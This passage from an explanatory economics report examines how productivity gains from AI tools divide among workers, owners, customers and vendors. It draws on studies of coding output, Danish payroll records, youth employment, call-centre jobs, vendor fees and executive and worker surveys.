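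The outcome is different if a small firm's main rival is a large one that already has the skills AI supplies. Fang and colleagues ran extra experiments on the chatbot, which allow a rough comparison. Set a shop's sales at 100 when it offers no help before a purchase. With human agents they would be about 112, with the AI chatbot alone about 116, and with AI backed by human agents 125. A large shop with agents therefore starts 12% ahead of a small shop with no help. If both add AI, the large shop is about 7% ahead. The small shop catches up somewhat, but AI works best alongside staff the small shop doesn't have. (The figures come from separate experiments, and the advantage of AI with agents over agents alone is only weakly significant.)

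On a marketplace, some of the gain may go to shoppers and the platform. A seller with a better description may take sales from a seller with a worse one, but that advantage disappears once the platform writes good descriptions for everyone. Shoppers still benefit from knowing what they are buying, and products with AI-written descriptions had 3.9% fewer returns. The platform benefits if shoppers spend more in total. Fang and colleagues estimated the extra spending from four of the AI features at about $5 per customer a year, but did not measure how much of it the sellers kept. They also left open whether competition would cancel out the gains once the whole industry used AI.

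Answering that would require a trial that gave a tool to every business in some towns and none in others, then compared prices and total profits. The 640 Kenyan owners were spread across the country, so few were likely to be competing with each other. Loyalty schemes were among the adviser's most frequent suggestions. If every stall at the minibus terminus started one, the owners would all be giving away free meals and none would stand out, though their customers would eat more cheaply.

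## How the gains are divided among workers, owners, customers and vendors

When an AI tool saves a worker an hour, the worker may produce more, take more care over the same work or go home early. Extra output earns money only if somebody buys it, so much of the gain may never become money to share. Any money it does earn can go to the worker as pay, to the owner as profit, to customers through lower prices or to the vendor as its fee. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a productivity gain that workers receive as pay.

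### From saved time to finished work

GitHub records each stage of a programmer's work, so researchers can see where a gain at one stage fails to reach the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It studies three generations of coding tools: tools that suggest code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. It compares each new user with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now look like non-users have AI tools that the records miss.

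| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the project and prepare the release.

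They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Suppose that a product needs code, A, and human review, H, in equal measure. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

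Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises A to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. An unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, and the study's own model has several stages in a row. Still, the example shows why a tool that only writes more code may add little to output.

Released software may also find no users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, which include Apple's and Google's app stores. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of the apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where the gains could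 be larger. Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, though the fall from 180% to 30% is an unflattering result.

When AI saves one programmer time, it can create work for a colleague. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that engineers can end up helping co-workers whose AI-written software is incomplete. Low-quality AI submissions have also taken up the main developers' time on some open-source projects.

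Other office workers save less time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to help, including accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Marketing professionals reported saving 6.1% and teachers 0.7%. These figures are rough because respondents chose from bands such as "15 to 60 minutes" a day, and the researchers assigned each band a single value.

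Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. Some may have been reluctant to admit to breaks or leisure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most saved time goes back into work.

AI created new work for some workers. Among chatbot users, 8% of those whose employers had not promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had. Reviewing AI output and keeping AI use ethical and legal made up 35% of the new tasks, and fitting AI into existing routines made up 26%. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it. Pupils may have saved time on homework that their teachers then had to spend longer checking.

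### From finished work to pay

Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay using monthly payroll records, which Statistics Denmark could link to the survey answers, instead of workers' impressions. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employers encouraged chatbot use and about 4% more if not, but the gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. Similarly, workers who used computers in the 1980s earned more than those who didn't, but DiNardo and Pischke later found that German workers who used pencils also earned more.

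Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare how pay changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years later, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

To "rule out" an effect, researchers use a confidence interval, which is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If they repeated the study many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. A result is "not significant" if the range includes zero, but that doesn't show that the effect is zero. Any effect is probably small if such a range is narrow, but the study may have missed a large one if it is wide.

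The Danish range of possible pay effects is narrow by the usual standards, but not compared with the time people saved. If users' output rose by 3%, in line with their saved time, a 2% pay rise would pass on two-thirds of that gain, and the payroll records can't rule out a rise of that size. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out pay effects above 1% and estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain was passed on in pay. The main text of the newer version does not repeat that estimate.

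Workers' own answers support the lower figures. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. Users reported an average pay increase of 0.19% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 0.05% if they did not. If both groups saved 3% of their time, pass-through was about 6% and 2% respectively. People can't easily know what they would have earned without AI, but they would probably have noticed if their employers had passed on most of the gain. At 3% to 7% pass-through, a worker on $5,000 a month who becomes 3% more productive gets $4.50 to $10.50 of the extra $150.

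Employer encouragement clearly increased chatbot use. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% did so daily. The shares were 76% and 18% where employers encouraged use, and 93% and 28% where they also provided a company chatbot and training. In the earlier version, encouragement also narrowed the gap between men and women from about 12 percentage points to 5. Users whose employers encouraged them also reported saving more time and doing better work, but their recorded pay rose no faster than other workers'. The same was true of daily users and of users who said they saved over an hour a day.

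In economic theory, employers have less reason to share a gain that comes from something they bought, because workers can't take it to another job and so have less bargaining power. If a worker instead learns to use a chatbot that anyone can get, rival employers should be willing to pay more for that skill, and the current employer has to match them. Employers buy most specialised tools and connect them to their own data, so workers should get a smaller share of the gains from these tools than from general assistants. The Danish evidence does not fit this well, because even people who used chatbots without encouragement got no visible pay rise, and the reported effects were slightly larger with encouragement. Workers may also accept the same pay because AI makes the job more pleasant.

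Rigid pay scales can't fully explain the lack of a clear effect on pay. Most Danish teachers' pay depends on a central agreement, while software developers negotiate individually, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear effect for either group. Gains should reach workers fastest where pay changes automatically with output, as with doctors' bonuses for billed work, but no study has yet measured whether doctors' pay rises through those bonuses.

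Workers may also benefit by changing occupation. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or office work, which require no formal licence. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raised their pay, because most of the comparison group did not change occupation, and changing jobs often brings a rise anyway. Only about three of the 12 points came from moving into better-paid occupations. The move may also have led to the chatbot use, since people who have just started a new job may find a chatbot more useful.

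By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. Both findings could be true if employers raised everyone's pay in an exposed occupation, since Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users in the same occupation. But 99.5% of Danish non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20%. An effect on whole occupations therefore seems unlikely in Denmark, at least up to the end of 2024, when the data end.

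### Could the saved hours have become lost jobs?

Employers can also benefit from saved time by employing fewer people. Most studies that compare more and less exposed occupations find no clear job losses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a loss those studies could have missed.

American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. By their estimates, an hour of use saved a little over 20 minutes. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in an occupation would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent using AI.

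Meng and Chen then repeated two published comparisons with data from the government's main labour survey. In one, employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1% more than elsewhere between early 2022 and early 2026, with a confidence interval from about 5% less to 8% more. By their calculation, the pessimistic end corresponds to an employment loss of 0.39% for every 1% of working time spent using AI. The loss would be 0.36% if employers turned every saved hour into lost employment, so the data can't rule that out. In the other comparison, the corresponding figures were 0.45% and 0.35%.

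The same data are compatible with no job losses, or with modest growth. The conversion depends on several assumptions, including that people's actual AI use rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure. Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results, and one of their checks ruled out full conversion until they ran more simulations. Their basic point does not depend on these details. If AI saves about 2% of working hours, a study that could miss a 5% fall in employment is weak evidence about where those hours went.

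The Danish workplace evidence has a similar problem. Encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots by about 35 percentage points, and users saved about 3% of their hours, so encouraged workplaces saved roughly 1% more of their total hours than others. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out only employment effects above 2%, so they would probably not have detected the effect even if every saved hour had become lost employment. The Danish evidence on young workers is more precise. Meng and Chen estimate that lost jobs for young people could account for at most about 34% to 43% of the time saved, assuming that nobody else's employment changed.

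### Young workers and call centres

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of the exposed young workers was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

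Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was stable or growing where people mostly use it for assistance. It also fell in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice. This suggests that AI replaces knowledge learned at university more easily than knowledge learned at work. Base pay, which excludes bonuses, changed little.

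Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these patterns do not prove that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began to open before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation for the fall in hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, notes that the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Two studies found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two dates. Remote work may also have made it harder to train beginners, leading employers to prefer experienced staff. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, a more plausible date for an effect of AI. Meng and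 Chen add that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008. But the gap has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked.

Denmark offers a more direct test because Humlum and Vestergaard could see which workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Young people's employment in several exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at those workplaces, which could explain at most about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. An employer that doesn't yet encourage AI use could still stop hiring graduates because it expects AI to do their work soon. The Danish data also end in 2024, and the American gap has grown since.

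AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring since 2024 and little of the earlier fall. There is no sign of an equivalent loss in the overall labour market. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 percentage points in the least exposed fifth. Another study that SIEPR cites found that firms increased employment by 10% in the two years after buying AI for their staff, but growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

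Any effect of AI on employment ought to appear early in call centres. In the support-agent trial, agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, so a company with a fixed number of problems would need about 13% fewer agent hours. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

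If companies use AI to move jobs abroad, owners gain from lower wages, workers in poorer countries gain jobs and workers in richer ones lose them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that overseas call-centre employment was still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that employers can hire across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. In the Philippines, the call-centre industry's association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times, though this figure includes other outsourced office work.

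Very little of this evidence concerns specialised tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do, but do not observe which products workers use. The Danish workers mostly used ChatGPT, and Revelio Labs' totals do not show which call centres have AI. The clearest job loss from a specialised tool is much smaller and occurred at the University of Wisconsin's health system, where AI scribes largely replaced virtual human scribes.

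### Profits, prices and the vendor's fee

Suppose a worker costs an employer $6,000 a month, and a $30 tool saves 3% of the worker's 160-hour month. The saved time is worth $180. If the firm sells the extra work and 5% of that $180 is passed on to the worker, the worker gets $9. The table gives four possible outcomes.

| What happens to the saved time | Worker | Owner | Customers | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
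| The firm sells the extra work | $9 | $141 | $0 | $30 |
| Rivals get the tool too, and prices fall | $9 | $0 | $141 | $30 |
| It goes into work that brings in no money | $0 | −$30 | $0 | $30 |
| The worker goes home early | 4.8 hours | −$30 | $0 | $30 |

The Danish answers suggest that the last outcome is uncommon, but they do not show how often the new work earned money. Executives' answers suggest that it seldom did. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee. If competition forces a firm to do 3% more work for the same money, its sales per employee do not change, and the whole gain goes to its customers. The answers suggest that most owners have gained little so far, but they can't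 show whether customers have gained.

Evidence on prices is scarcer. So far, customers seem more likely to get faster or better service than lower prices. For example, accountants who used AI closed their clients' books a week sooner, while most solo and small law firms said AI had not changed their pricing. In American medicine, patients and insurers may pay more, since bills tend to rise when doctors get a scribe.

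AI scribes also allow a rough estimate of the vendor's share. The cheapest commercial scribes would take 59% of the extra $167 a month per clinician that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated, while the most expensive cost more than three times the full $167. Hospitals that pay such prices presumably expect to save on human scribes, keep tired doctors from leaving or bill more than the study measured.

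Vendors have to pay for computing, staff and often another company's model out of the fees they charge. Humlum and Vestergaard found that most customised company chatbots in Denmark were ChatGPT or OpenAI's models with small additions such as data security and custom prompts. When a specialised tool works this way, part of its price goes to the model's maker. Reliable figures on specialised vendors' profits are scarce, because private companies in the United States don't have to publish their accounts, and large ones rarely report the margin on a single product.

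*Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push down the price of the underlying models, which would lower a specialised vendor's costs. The vendor could keep the savings only until a rival offered the same tool for less. Doctors can already get free products from Doximity and OpenAI, which limits what vendors can charge for plain transcription. Vendors can more easily keep their prices up if their tools are hard to replace because they connect to a hospital's records or help with its billing.

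### What executives and workers expect

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Slightly more than half of the productivity gain would therefore come from higher output and the rest from fewer jobs. The job losses would total about 1.75 million across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Executives of large firms expect deeper cuts, as do executives of shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants.

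Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Comparing this with the executives' forecast is uneven because the researchers surveyed employees only in the United States but executives in all four countries. The executives' forecast is more informative because they know more about their firms' hiring plans. But nearly all of them had just reported no effect over the previous three years, so their forecast rests mostly on expectations rather than observed effects.

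Workers are gloomier in polls that ask about the whole economy. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, polled 1,533 American adults in the workforce with Ipsos in June and reported the results in *AI at Work* (2026). In the poll, 51% said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. The margin of error was 2.7 points.

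Workers' views of how AI would affect their own jobs differed by education, pay and race. Among those with a college degree, 46% said AI would help with their work and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Among workers earning less than $50,000, 10% expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. Black workers were also more likely than white workers to expect this, at 12% compared with 4%.

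The American Job Quality Study, by Gallup and two non-profit organisations, had a similar result. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that people likely to hold upper-level positions have had most of the benefits so far. In the study, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work.

These polls are better evidence of what workers believe than of who will gain, because many respondents had never used AI in their jobs. In the Groundwork poll, 41% of unemployed people said AI was harming their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people. Some of the unemployed may have lost a job to AI, but others may blame it for a job search that is difficult for other reasons. Workers are right that little of the gain has reached their pay, at least in the Danish records. Their belief that owners will get it instead is still a forecast, since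 most executives say AI has not yet raised their firms' productivity.
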